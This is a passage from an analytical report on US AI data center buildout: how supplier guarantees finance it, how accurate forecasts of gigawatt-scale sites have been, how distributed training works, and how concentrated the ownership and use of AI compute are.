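B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders, which would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of that difference, because A2 lenders are also repaid first.

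#### Supplier financing

Broadcom and Nvidia are both helping to finance customers' purchases of their products. Google is also helping to finance Anthropic's buildings. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents them from the developers, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. In return for its promise at one site, Google received the right to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

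Nvidia says it also invested $1.5 billion directly in SB Energy when it made the guarantee, and is setting up financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock and others to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time.

The concern is that Nvidia funds customers who then buy its chips, making the sales look like independent demand. Fortune (2026) links this concern to the size of the Ohio guarantee, which Nvidia had reportedly considered setting at about $250 billion. Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit on the direct effect so far. In the six months to July 2026, it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and had $177.8 billion in revenue (Nvidia, 2026). Even if all that money had come back as chip orders, it would have paid for less than a quarter of sales. The effect of guarantees is harder to judge because Nvidia pays nothing unless the company it backs fails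 to meet its obligations.

### Who loses if demand falls short

| Way of paying | Who loses first | Who may lose next |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own cash | Microsoft's shareholders | Nobody else directly |
| Microsoft's bonds | Microsoft's shareholders | Bondholders, if the whole company can't pay |
| Hyperion's separate company | Meta, while its lease lasts | The venture's investors and lenders, if Meta leaves |
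| The Ohio lease | OpenAI and its investors | Nvidia, up to $105 billion, then SB Energy and its lenders |
| Anthropic's chip loans | Anthropic and its investors | B lenders and Broadcom, then A1 and A2 lenders |

If Anthropic defaulted just after drawing the full $34.5 billion and the racks sold for 40% of that, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive the entire $13.8 billion. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $16.2 billion they were owed, well within its reported limit of $29 billion, and the B lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion. In practice, Broadcom might take over the lease instead.

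These guarantees offer the least protection in a general slump. If one tenant fails while demand for computing stays strong, the landlord finds a new tenant and the guarantor pays little. If demand falls everywhere, the old equipment sells badly and the guarantor's own sales drop at the same time. Nvidia could probably survive paying the full $105 billion, since it made a profit of $59.7 billion in the quarter to July. But its cash and debt securities were only $56.6 billion, and its profit would be far lower in a slump.

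### The overbuilding debate

Those who warn of overbuilding argue that companies are spending far ahead of revenue. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* puts direct AI revenue at about 15% of AI capital spending. It cites a calculation by David Cahn, of the investment firm Sequoia, that the industry needs $600 billion in annual revenue to justify its infrastructure but earns perhaps $50 billion to $100 billion.

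Revenue has grown quickly, so the lower end of that range is out of date. By May 2026, Anthropic alone had passed $47 billion in annualized revenue, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, Microsoft's Azure was up 48% and Amazon's cloud business 39%. Microsoft also has $677 billion in signed contracts still to deliver. However, FactSet notes that the large companies all depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a setback at either could hurt several of them at once.

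AI companies find demand hard to predict. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound until "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide" a year or two ahead, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). A data center takes about a year or two to build. A company has to turn customers away if it orders too little capacity and may be unable to pay if it orders too much.

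Whether companies can raise the money at all is also disputed. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in its report on a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which rent out GPUs. It cites a McKinsey forecast of 156 GW of demand by 2030, which would cost almost $7 trillion to meet.

Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025. Investors have since lent nearly that much, including the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, and arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. Investors who were willing to lend then should be willing to lend more now. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW in a similar way through 2028.

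The case study is persuasive evidence that money is available, but it doesn't show that the investments will pay off, because lenders can misjudge them. It also covers only one company, whose revenue then grew fivefold in a few months, and most of the loans relied on Broadcom or Google. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW of chips would cost $690 billion, nearly as much as the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. Suppliers can't offer guarantees on that scale without taking serious risk themselves.

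Companies could still raise money in late 2026, but investors had become more demanding. An Amazon bond sale in mid-2026 attracted orders for 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in March. Meta's shares fell 7% after its third-quarter results and Alphabet's fell more than 12%, although weak advertising revenue and investment losses also hurt Alphabet. S&P expects the big spenders' free cash flow to recover only by 2029, according to Yicai. A lack of financing is unlikely to stop the sites that should open in 2027, since much of their money is already committed. Plans for 2028 and later are at greater risk, because their builders still have to raise most of the money, and a year of disappointing revenue could make lenders much less willing to lend.

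## How accurate were the forecasts, and how should the next one be made?

Forecasters were right that the first gigawatt sites would open in 2026, but they expected more of them, and sooner. Epoch AI's list from November 2025 had five US sites passing a gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. By December, only three had done so, each roughly two to four months late. If similar delays continue, US companies will probably control two or three sites with a gigawatt of IT power at the end of 2027, compared with two in December 2026.

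### The long-range forecasts

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, projected a training cluster of about 1 GW around 2026. Two months after it was published, the most computing power at any one site was 80,000 H100e, at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, according to Epoch AI. That is about 5% of what Colossus 2 has now. Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt on time by either measure of power, but SpaceX rents part of it to other companies, so not all of it is necessarily used as one training cluster. It is unclear whether any single training run has used a gigawatt.

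In April 2025, Epoch AI found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year. Extending the trend gave 9 GW in 2030. Halving that for each year before 2030 gives about 560 MW for 2026, or 1.1 GW at the end of 2026 if the 9 GW refers to the start of 2030. Colossus 2 is ahead of the trend either way, so this forecast has been too low so far.

In a later report, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that training a leading model could take more than 4 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. That is less than half of 9 GW, but it is for one training run, which may use only part of a site or be spread over several.

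### Epoch AI's list for 2026

Epoch AI's November 2025 list is the best test because it named sites and months. The dates below are based on Epoch AI's later timelines and use the same cooling allowances as the December 2026 count.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | Estimated date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April to June 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
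| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, "borderline" | Not reached, no growth projected | Unknown |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Projected for January to July 2027 | 8 to 14 months |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

Five buildings that opened at New Carlisle around March 23 raised the facility's power from about 750 MW to 1,090 MW. Colossus 2's estimated power was below a gigawatt on April 6 and above it on June 15. If it grew steadily between those dates, it passed a gigawatt around May 10.

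The three sites that reached gigawatt scale were about three months late on average, but that average excludes the worst cases. The median delay across all five sites is four months, treating Atlanta's as the longest.

The delay looks worse when forecasting the number of sites. The list implied that the third gigawatt site would come in March, or in May without the borderline case in Atlanta, but it came in November.

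#### Late sites and smaller sites

Atlanta missed the forecast mainly because of its size. Epoch AI estimates that all four buildings were running by mid-June, but together they fall short of a gigawatt. Adding a few months to every date on the list would still have predicted five sites of at least a gigawatt by December, so a forecaster also has to allow for sites that turn out smaller than expected.

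Prometheus was later and smaller than forecast. According to the *Changelog*, an industry expert told Epoch AI in April 2026 that the campus's first tent was not for AI and that five ordinary data centers did not contain the H100s Epoch AI had attributed to them. Removing these buildings cut the projected computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

Even the estimate of the computing capacity already running at Prometheus proved far too high. In June, Epoch AI believed that the site had set a new computing record in late May with about 760,000 H100e. After the infrared video in August, its timeline gave only 419,000 for the same date. Forecasts that start from an estimate of such a site's current capacity will include this kind of error.

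#### How firm the scores are

Some of the "actual" dates, including those for New Carlisle and Abilene, are themselves estimates. Epoch AI set the November date for Abilene in April, when it postponed the last two buildings from July. New images or company statements could still change the scores, but they are unlikely to show that the sites met the dates on the original list.

Epoch AI's other predictions from November 2025 were mixed:

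- It expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026. The latest estimate is 1.475 million, only 5% higher.
- It expected the first phase at Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026, and Microsoft announced it in mid-April.
- It expected the whole Wisconsin site by September 2027, with 3.3 GW of facility power. Epoch AI now expects completion in May 2028, with 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

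### Were half of the 2026 projects late?

Some reports in spring 2026 were much more pessimistic, claiming that half of the US data center capacity due that year would be delayed or canceled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the claim to an April 1 Bloomberg article. According to the paper, the article's data came from Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to open in the United States in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction.

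Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts, reply that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, not counting what other developers were building for them. They also argue that most of the supposedly late capacity was never likely to open in 2026. For example, the developer Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images showed no physical progress.

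Their own forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. Their forecast for data centers that other companies build and lease out had changed by less than 5%.

Knuhtsen and colleagues acknowledge that projects do run late. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. It took 10 or 11 months, partly because suppliers were late and partly because installing the power and cooling equipment took much longer than putting up the shell. At the Stargate site in New Mexico, Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects 2029 because the campus needs a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators then opened a full review.

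SemiAnalysis has the better argument about sites already under construction. Nobody canceled any of the five sites on Epoch AI's list. But a forecast can stay the same and still be wrong, so the fair test is how much capacity exists at the end of the year. Year-end totals also don't show short delays. Colossus 2 could slip from February to May without changing the December 2026 total. A 1% revision is therefore consistent with a typical delay of several months.

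Pessimism makes sense for projects that have only been announced. The Uptime Institute's assumed success rates for proposals above 100 MW imply that only about 25% of the planned power will be used. That figure would be far too low for buildings that already have roofs and chillers.

### What the trends predict

A trend forecast plots the record at each date on a logarithmic scale, fits a straight line and extends it. With a constant doubling time, the formula is:

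future record = current record × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months)

Epoch AI found that record IT power doubled every ten months. If that pace continued, the record would rise from 1,246 MW at the end of November 2026 to about 3,070 MW at the end of 2027 (1,246 × 2^(13 ÷ 10)). Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Colossus 2, with 1,776 MW. The trend gives about 4,190 MW by mid-May 2028, when the largest planned site, Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW.

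The line Epoch AI fitted in June 2026 shows computing capacity doubling every seven months, from 93,000 H100e in August 2024 to about 1.44 million at the end of November 2026. The current estimate for Colossus 2 is 2% above the line, but until Epoch AI revised that estimate on November 27, it was 1.11 million, almost a quarter below the line.

By the end of 2027, the same line reaches 5.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's highest June projection for any site in 2027 was 3.5 million H100e, at QTS Cedar Rapids that November. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Cottier (2026) expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

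A forecast one year ahead should give construction plans more weight than the trend. Any site that will have a gigawatt of IT power at the end of 2027 has almost certainly broken ground already, since Colossus 2 took up to 1.7 years to reach that level and New Carlisle took 2.7. A 3 GW site due in a year would be hard to overlook. The trend could still hold if SpaceX expands Colossus 2 as quickly as Musk says, but the plans Epoch AI considers credible are well below the trend.

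There are few construction plans to guide a forecast for 2030, and a small change in the assumed doubling time changes the result greatly. Doubling every 12 months would produce a 21 GW site at the end of that year, while doubling every ten months would produce a 37 GW site, with more than twice the combined IT power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database today. Even the 21 GW site would cost about $800 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt, so growth will probably slow before then.

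### Writing a question that can be scored

A forecast of "how many gigawatt sites the US will have" can't be scored fairly, because the answer in December 2026 was two, three or at least four depending on the definition. A better question would be:

*How many sites will have at least 1,000 MW of operational IT power on December 31, 2027, in AI chips that belong to companies whose ultimate parent is based in the United States?*

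It needs the following rules:

| Part | Rule | Case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and measure | At least 1,000 MW of IT power, with a separate question for facility power | Abilene passes only by facility power |
| Operational test | Chips installed and ready to use | Musk presented Colossus 2 as a gigawatt site when it had 350 MW of cooling |
| Boundary | Buildings within 10 km that share a chip owner | Microsoft's expansion next to Oracle's buildings in Abilene |
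| Control | Home country of the chip owner's ultimate parent; only that country's share of a mixed site counts | Stargate UAE, where G42 or Oracle may own the chips |
| Unknown owner | The source's most likely owner | QTS Cedar Rapids, where Meta is a guess |
| Source | Epoch AI's downloadable database, with a named judge if it closes | SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI rank the same sites differently |
| Date | Capacity on December 31, 2027, as listed on March 31, 2028 | Images and filings often arrive months late |
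| Revisions | Changes after March 31, 2028 do not count | Colossus 2 gained 300 MW in one revision |

The test for "operational" matters because companies use the word differently. Epoch AI notes that some call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when its computers come online.

The answer can depend on the rule for handling revisions. The US count rose from one to two on November 27, 2026 only because of the revision to Colossus 2. Waiting three months before reading the data would allow time for many such corrections. It would also help with buildings that Epoch AI counts because a projected date has arrived, such as the last two at New Carlisle. A longer wait would improve the data further but delay the answer.

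#### A question that closes in December 2026

A related question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025), concerns the largest US data center planned for completion by the end of 2030. The possible answers are six ranges, from less than 3,000 MW to 6,000 MW or more. When the question opened in December 2025, the largest plan was Fairwater Wisconsin, at 3,328 MW.

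Some of the rules are very good because they name the source, the column of the data file and the time of day when the organizers will read it. But the column is called only "Power (MW)", and Epoch AI has since changed the main measure in its rankings from facility power to IT power. Wisconsin's current plan is 2,263 MW of IT power or roughly 2,700 MW of facility power, so the lowest range looks likely to be correct either way. It would be wrong only if Epoch AI used facility power and applied a peak PUE above 1.32 to the site.

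The word "announced" is a bigger problem, because Epoch AI leaves out sites where construction has not started. SB Energy's 8 GW campus for OpenAI in Ohio has been announced, and counting it would move the answer from the lowest range to the highest. But the rules give priority to the database, which does not list the campus among its largest planned sites. A forecaster who read only the title could therefore have judged the industry's plans correctly and still chosen the wrong range.

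The question also measures plans rather than working sites. The result will probably be a smaller maximum than a year earlier, but that would be a poor measure of growth, since the number of operating gigawatt sites rose in the same period.

### A forecast for the end of 2027

The table below applies the proposed question to each site and adds the median four-month delay to Epoch AI's current dates. The probabilities are judgments based on the evidence described under the table.

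| Site | Epoch AI's date for 1 GW of IT power | With a four-month delay | Chance by IT power | Chance by facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Reached | Reached | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| New Carlisle | Reached | Reached | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | March 2028 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Hyperion | 2028 | 2028 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | September 2028 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
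| Meta Prometheus | July 2028 | November 2028 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Stargate Abilene | None | None | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | None | None | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Google's Goodnight | Unclear | Unclear | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Microsoft's Abilene expansion | Unclear | Unclear | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Other Stargate sites | 2028 or later | 2028 or later | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| New SpaceX sites | Unclear | Unclear | 0.25 | 0.35 |
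| Any other site | Unclear | Unclear | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Expected number of sites | | | about 2.8 | about 5.6 |

#### The sites that already count

Colossus 2 is nearly certain to stay above a gigawatt in Epoch AI's database. New Carlisle is less safe, because a downward revision of 4% would remove it and its next buildings are not due until March 2028. Its chance of still being listed above a gigawatt, as it is now, is 0.80. The 0.56 in the December 2026 calculation is lower because it was the chance that the site's true power exceeds a gigawatt.

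#### The sites that could join them

QTS Cedar Rapids is the most important borderline case. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,133 MW in November 2027, only about six weeks before the end of the year. Every site on the November 2025 list was at least two months late. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for small samples, adds one success and one failure to that record, which gives a 1 in 7 (14%) chance that the next site will be less than two months late. For Cedar Rapids, 20% seems fair because Epoch AI now allows more time for testing and the first three buildings already look finished.

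Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin would have to be early. Wisconsin could be, because Epoch AI gives a single date for nine new buildings, averaging 170 MW each, and Microsoft may open them in stages. After Building 2 opens, two more buildings would take the site past a gigawatt of IT power, and just one more would take it past a gigawatt of facility power.

Prometheus's existing plans are enough for it to reach a gigawatt of facility power. The later of its two projected dates is July 2027, and the usual delay would push that only to November. Whether the Atlanta campus gets there depends on who uses the two buildings now under construction. If Microsoft does and they are as large as the last two, the campus would have about 950 MW of IT power and more than 1.1 GW of facility power.

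The next two sites are harder to judge because their power needs depend heavily on which chips they use. In June, Epoch AI projected 2.0 million H100e at Google's Goodnight site in October 2027 and 1.5 million at Microsoft's Abilene expansion that November. With B300s, each would need well over a gigawatt of IT power. With chips as efficient as Nvidia's Rubin, Goodnight would need only about 570 MW of facility power and the Abilene expansion about 430 MW. Both dates are so late in the year that an ordinary delay would push the projected capacity into 2028.

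The remaining Stargate sites will probably come later. Epoch AI expects the site in Shackelford County, Texas, to reach 1,260 MW of IT power in October 2028. OpenAI has said that its sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027, and Epoch AI expects no more than 0.3 GW of that in Lordstown. Milam would then have to provide about 1.2 GW, though it had no operating capacity in Epoch AI's June data.

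A fast start doesn't guarantee that the rest of a project will stay on schedule. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe finished Abilene's first two buildings in 12 months, the fastest construction Cleanview had measured, but the last two buildings slipped by four months.

SpaceX is the largest source of uncertainty. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report that SpaceX has raised its 2027 target from 10 GW to about 13 GW, roughly as much as all the data center capacity Google has built since 1999. They found 3.6 GW under construction across several sites and think the target is possible. But Musk's dates have often been too early. A site that SpaceX started in mid-2026 might not reach a gigawatt of IT power until early 2028 if it is built at the pace of Colossus 2.

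#### The most likely count

If the outcomes are independent, the US count by IT power has about a 7% chance of being below two sites, 34% of being two, 36% of being three and 24% of being four or more. But a shortage of chips or turbines would delay many sites at once, and a faster SpaceX build-out could add more than one site, so the real chances of very low and very high counts are somewhat higher.

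Measured by facility power, the best guess is five or six sites, up from three. The increase is larger by this measure because several sites are already close to one gigawatt.

Epoch AI expects the first phase of QTS Cedar Rapids to open on December 31, 2026, another building at Prometheus on January 15, 2027, and Building 2 in Wisconsin on February 20. Forecasters can compare these dates with the actual openings to check whether four months is still a realistic delay. If all three open on time, Cedar Rapids should be considerably more likely to reach a gigawatt in 2027.

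## Does holding the largest sites shut out competitors?

Companies with gigawatt sites have not shut out competitors so far. Google is a leading AI developer without a measured gigawatt site, and Anthropic competes with it almost entirely on rented chips. Ownership of AI computing as a whole is a bigger concern, because five US companies hold most of it and several of them develop models that compete with those of the companies that rent from them.

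### Can several sites do the work of one?

Software splits the training of a large model among chips in two main ways, and they need very different connections:

- **Splitting the model:** each chip holds part of the model, and the chips exchange partial results several times in every layer. Suppose a model has 100 layers with four exchanges each. If every exchange had to travel from Texas to New York, the signal delay alone would add 400 × 12.5 milliseconds, or five seconds, each time the model processed a batch of text. Inside a rack, the same exchanges take microseconds, so this work normally stays in one building.
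- **Copying the model:** each group of chips holds a complete copy and processes different text. After every step, the groups average their *gradients*, the corrections that each group wants to make to the model's parameters (its internal numbers). They do this once per step, so the groups can be in different cities.

The second method still needs a lot of bandwidth. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, each correction takes 16 bits, and a step lasts 20 seconds:

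1. 1 trillion parameters × 16 bits = 16 terabits in each direction
2. 16 terabits ÷ 20 seconds = 0.8 terabits per second, if the sites can send data while they compute

One pair of modern long-distance fibers can carry tens of terabits per second, so this is feasible for a company with its own fiber network. Over an ordinary connection of 5 gigabits per second, each exchange would take almost an hour. A signal delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters in a 20-second step, but a fault at one site can hold up all the others.

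Large companies have for years trained single models across several data centers. Google reported in December 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, this way, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Microsoft, which links its Fairwater sites for this purpose, said in 2025 that it had added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in a year.

#### Training with less communication

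A newer method, DiLoCo, reduces the bandwidth needed by letting each site train alone for many steps. The sites then average the total change each has made to its copy of the model, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. If they do this every 100 steps, the two sites in the example need only 8 gigabits per second.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced a version that doesn't require the sites to keep pace with each other, so a slow or broken site no longer stops the rest (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters in four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. On standard language tests, the model matched one trained in a single data center.

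NeuronFeed, a technology news site, also reports that with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, while conventional training needed 198. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the site reports, the method kept 88% of its training efficiency, compared with 27% for standard methods.

These results may not extend to the largest models, because twelve billion parameters is small by late-2026 standards and averaging less often can make the combined update worse. Researchers are also still trying to reduce the time that sites spend waiting for each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact averaging with an approximate version, which kept chips much busier and produced models comparable or nearly comparable to DiLoCo's.

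#### Google's many sites

Google's data centers are the best evidence that a developer can do without a gigawatt site. Epoch AI's June 2026 data list 14 operating Google sites with a combined 1.8 million H100e. The largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000, roughly a fifth of what Colossus 2 has now. Google also wants to use idle chips across its network for training, according to *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026).

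A single large site is still simpler to run, and it helps a company without its own fiber network more than it helps Google. But the advantage is mostly convenience, because a rival with four 300 MW sites and good connections between them could probably train the same models. A company's total computing capacity is therefore a better measure of whether it can compete than the size of its largest site.

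### How concentrated is ownership?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in a market. It is 10,000 if one company has the whole market and close to zero if there are thousands of small companies. The US Justice Department considers a market moderately concentrated if its HHI is between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated if it is above 1,800.

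The table applies the index to AI chips at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figures for Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle are Epoch AI estimates reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The other two companies' figures come from Epoch AI's methodology.

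| Chip owner | Computing capacity (million H100e) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3 | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 | 2.8 | 8 |
| All others | 4.35 | 21.7 | 0 to 90 |
| Total | 20 | 100 | 1,265 to 1,355 |

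About a fifth of the total isn't broken down by company, but this can't change the result much. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. If none of the remaining owners is larger than CoreWeave, together they add at most 90 points. The remaining owners include all Chinese companies, which together hold just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

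An index of about 1,300 means ownership is moderately concentrated, about as concentrated as a market with eight companies of equal size. Google leads because of its own TPU chips, which provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents.

The shares have probably changed since then. Colossus 2 alone now has almost three times the computing capacity xAI owned at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from its second fiscal quarter of 2026 to its third. Google will not own all of those chips, because Anthropic is now leasing some from a separate company.

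#### Computing for rent

A developer looking for computing to rent faces a smaller market than the table suggests. Meta had no cloud business at the end of 2025, and Google says that only about half of its AI computing goes to Google Cloud. Leaving out Meta, xAI, Tesla, Chinese companies and half of Google's chips gives two possible results:

- If all the remaining small owners rent out their chips, the index is about 1,440.
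- If a large developer can only use the five biggest suppliers (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave), it is about 2,470.

Both results are rough, because Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their chips themselves. The second matters more for a company like Anthropic, which needs hundreds of thousands of chips at a time. A university that needs 100 has dozens of suppliers to choose from.

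### How concentrated is use?

The results change when computing is assigned to the company that uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading US developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The shares below divide its estimates by the roughly 16 million H100e that were probably operating then, assuming chips take three months to install after sale.

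| Developer | Computing used (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 10.9 | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 9.9 | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7.4 | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6.2 | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 3.8 | 15 |
| Total | 6.13 | | 38.3 | about 325 |

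These five account for only about 325 points. Even if every other user were as large as SpaceXAI, the index would be about 560. Google and Meta also use many chips outside their AI labs, for example to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Treating each company as a single user would raise the index, but probably not above 1,000.

Use is less concentrated than ownership, mainly because cloud companies divide their chips among many customers. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost no chips, but together they used nearly 3 million H100e that the first table lists under other companies.

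The index for the five developers alone is about 2,220. Five companies of equal size would score 2,000, so computing is divided fairly evenly among the five developers. This calculation leaves out every Chinese developer.

Use of computing could become much more concentrated. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's computing and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If they split the 80% equally, the two companies alone would contribute 3,200 points to the index, far more than all chip owners combined do today. This case is an illustration rather than a forecast, but both companies grew faster than the industry in 2025.

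### The arguments about competition

#### The cost of entry

The most obvious barrier is money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A new company would have to raise tens of billions of dollars a year to match that, and building its own gigawatt site would cost about $38 billion.

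Some newcomers have raised such sums. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by September 2024 it had the largest AI site in the world. CoreWeave grew from 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 to about 520,000 three years later. But Musk was one of the world's richest people, and xAI eventually became part of a much larger company.

A developer can also compete with far less computing if it accepts being somewhat behind the leaders. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024 with public weights, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Those chips have about 0.14% of the computing capacity now at Colossus 2, not counting what DeepSeek used for earlier experiments. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that a more recent open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Few customers need the best model for everything, so models like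 these limit what the leaders can charge.

Computing gets cheaper every year, which helps a newcomer match last year's best model, but matching this year's or serving hundreds of millions of users is still expensive. As Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes, people respond to cheaper computing by using more of it, so total spending keeps rising. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. GPU rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026 by May.

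#### Suppliers that are also rivals

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all rent computing to developers while also developing their own models. Such a supplier could charge a rival more, delay its access to new chips, or learn about its plans. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, told Network World that large cloud companies can influence prices and terms when they are "essentially the only game in town".

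So far, suppliers have mostly chosen to sell computing capacity to competitors rather than shut them out. SpaceX rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, and Google supplies Anthropic with TPUs even though Claude competes with Gemini. Idle chips lose value quickly, so refusing a large customer is expensive, especially if a competing cloud company would take the business.

Tenants also protect themselves by using several suppliers. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, while OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia computing because it could credibly threaten to switch to Google's TPU chips, even though it had not yet installed any.

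This protection is weaker when chips are scarce. SpaceX can end Anthropic's contract on 90 days' notice, and no other supplier could easily replace that many chips in three months. There is little public evidence that cloud companies have cut off AI rivals, but being able to do so gives them bargaining power even if they never do.

#### Investments tied to computing

Cloud companies often invest in their own customers, as Nvidia does. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. A month later, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure computing, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

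Such deals may reserve the best customers for companies that can afford to invest in those customers. A smaller cloud company might offer a better price and still lose the contract. An investor with rights over a developer's decisions may also discourage the developer from competing too hard.

On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have become serious competitors to Google without this money. The deals have also become less exclusive. Microsoft once had the right to be OpenAI's only cloud supplier, and later the right to match other offers, which it gave up in the October 2025 agreement. Anthropic has taken money from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so none of them can easily hold it to an exclusive deal. The risk is greatest for a young developer whose only investor is also its only supplier.

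#### First claim on chips

Large companies can reserve scarce parts years ahead. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) reports that large technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to these purchases by August 2026. Google committed the most, at $811 billion. A smaller buyer that can't make such commitments may have to wait for parts.

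A smaller company will probably also pay more for its equipment. Hyperscalers pay about 5 to 10% less for Nvidia servers than specialist cloud companies, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Epoch AI uses. If a hyperscaler pays $26 billion for a gigawatt's servers and networks, the same equipment would cost a smaller company roughly $1.4 billion to $2.9 billion more. That is a real disadvantage, but not enough to keep an efficient competitor out.

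Nvidia sells a large share of its data center products to companies other than its largest buyers. In the quarter to January 2026, the largest buyers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue, and sales to other customers grew faster. Chen (2026) finds in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* that the five largest cloud operators spent 26.8 cents of every dollar of capital expenditure on Nvidia products in the June quarter, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. They spent part of the difference on their own chips, which leaves more of Nvidia's for others.

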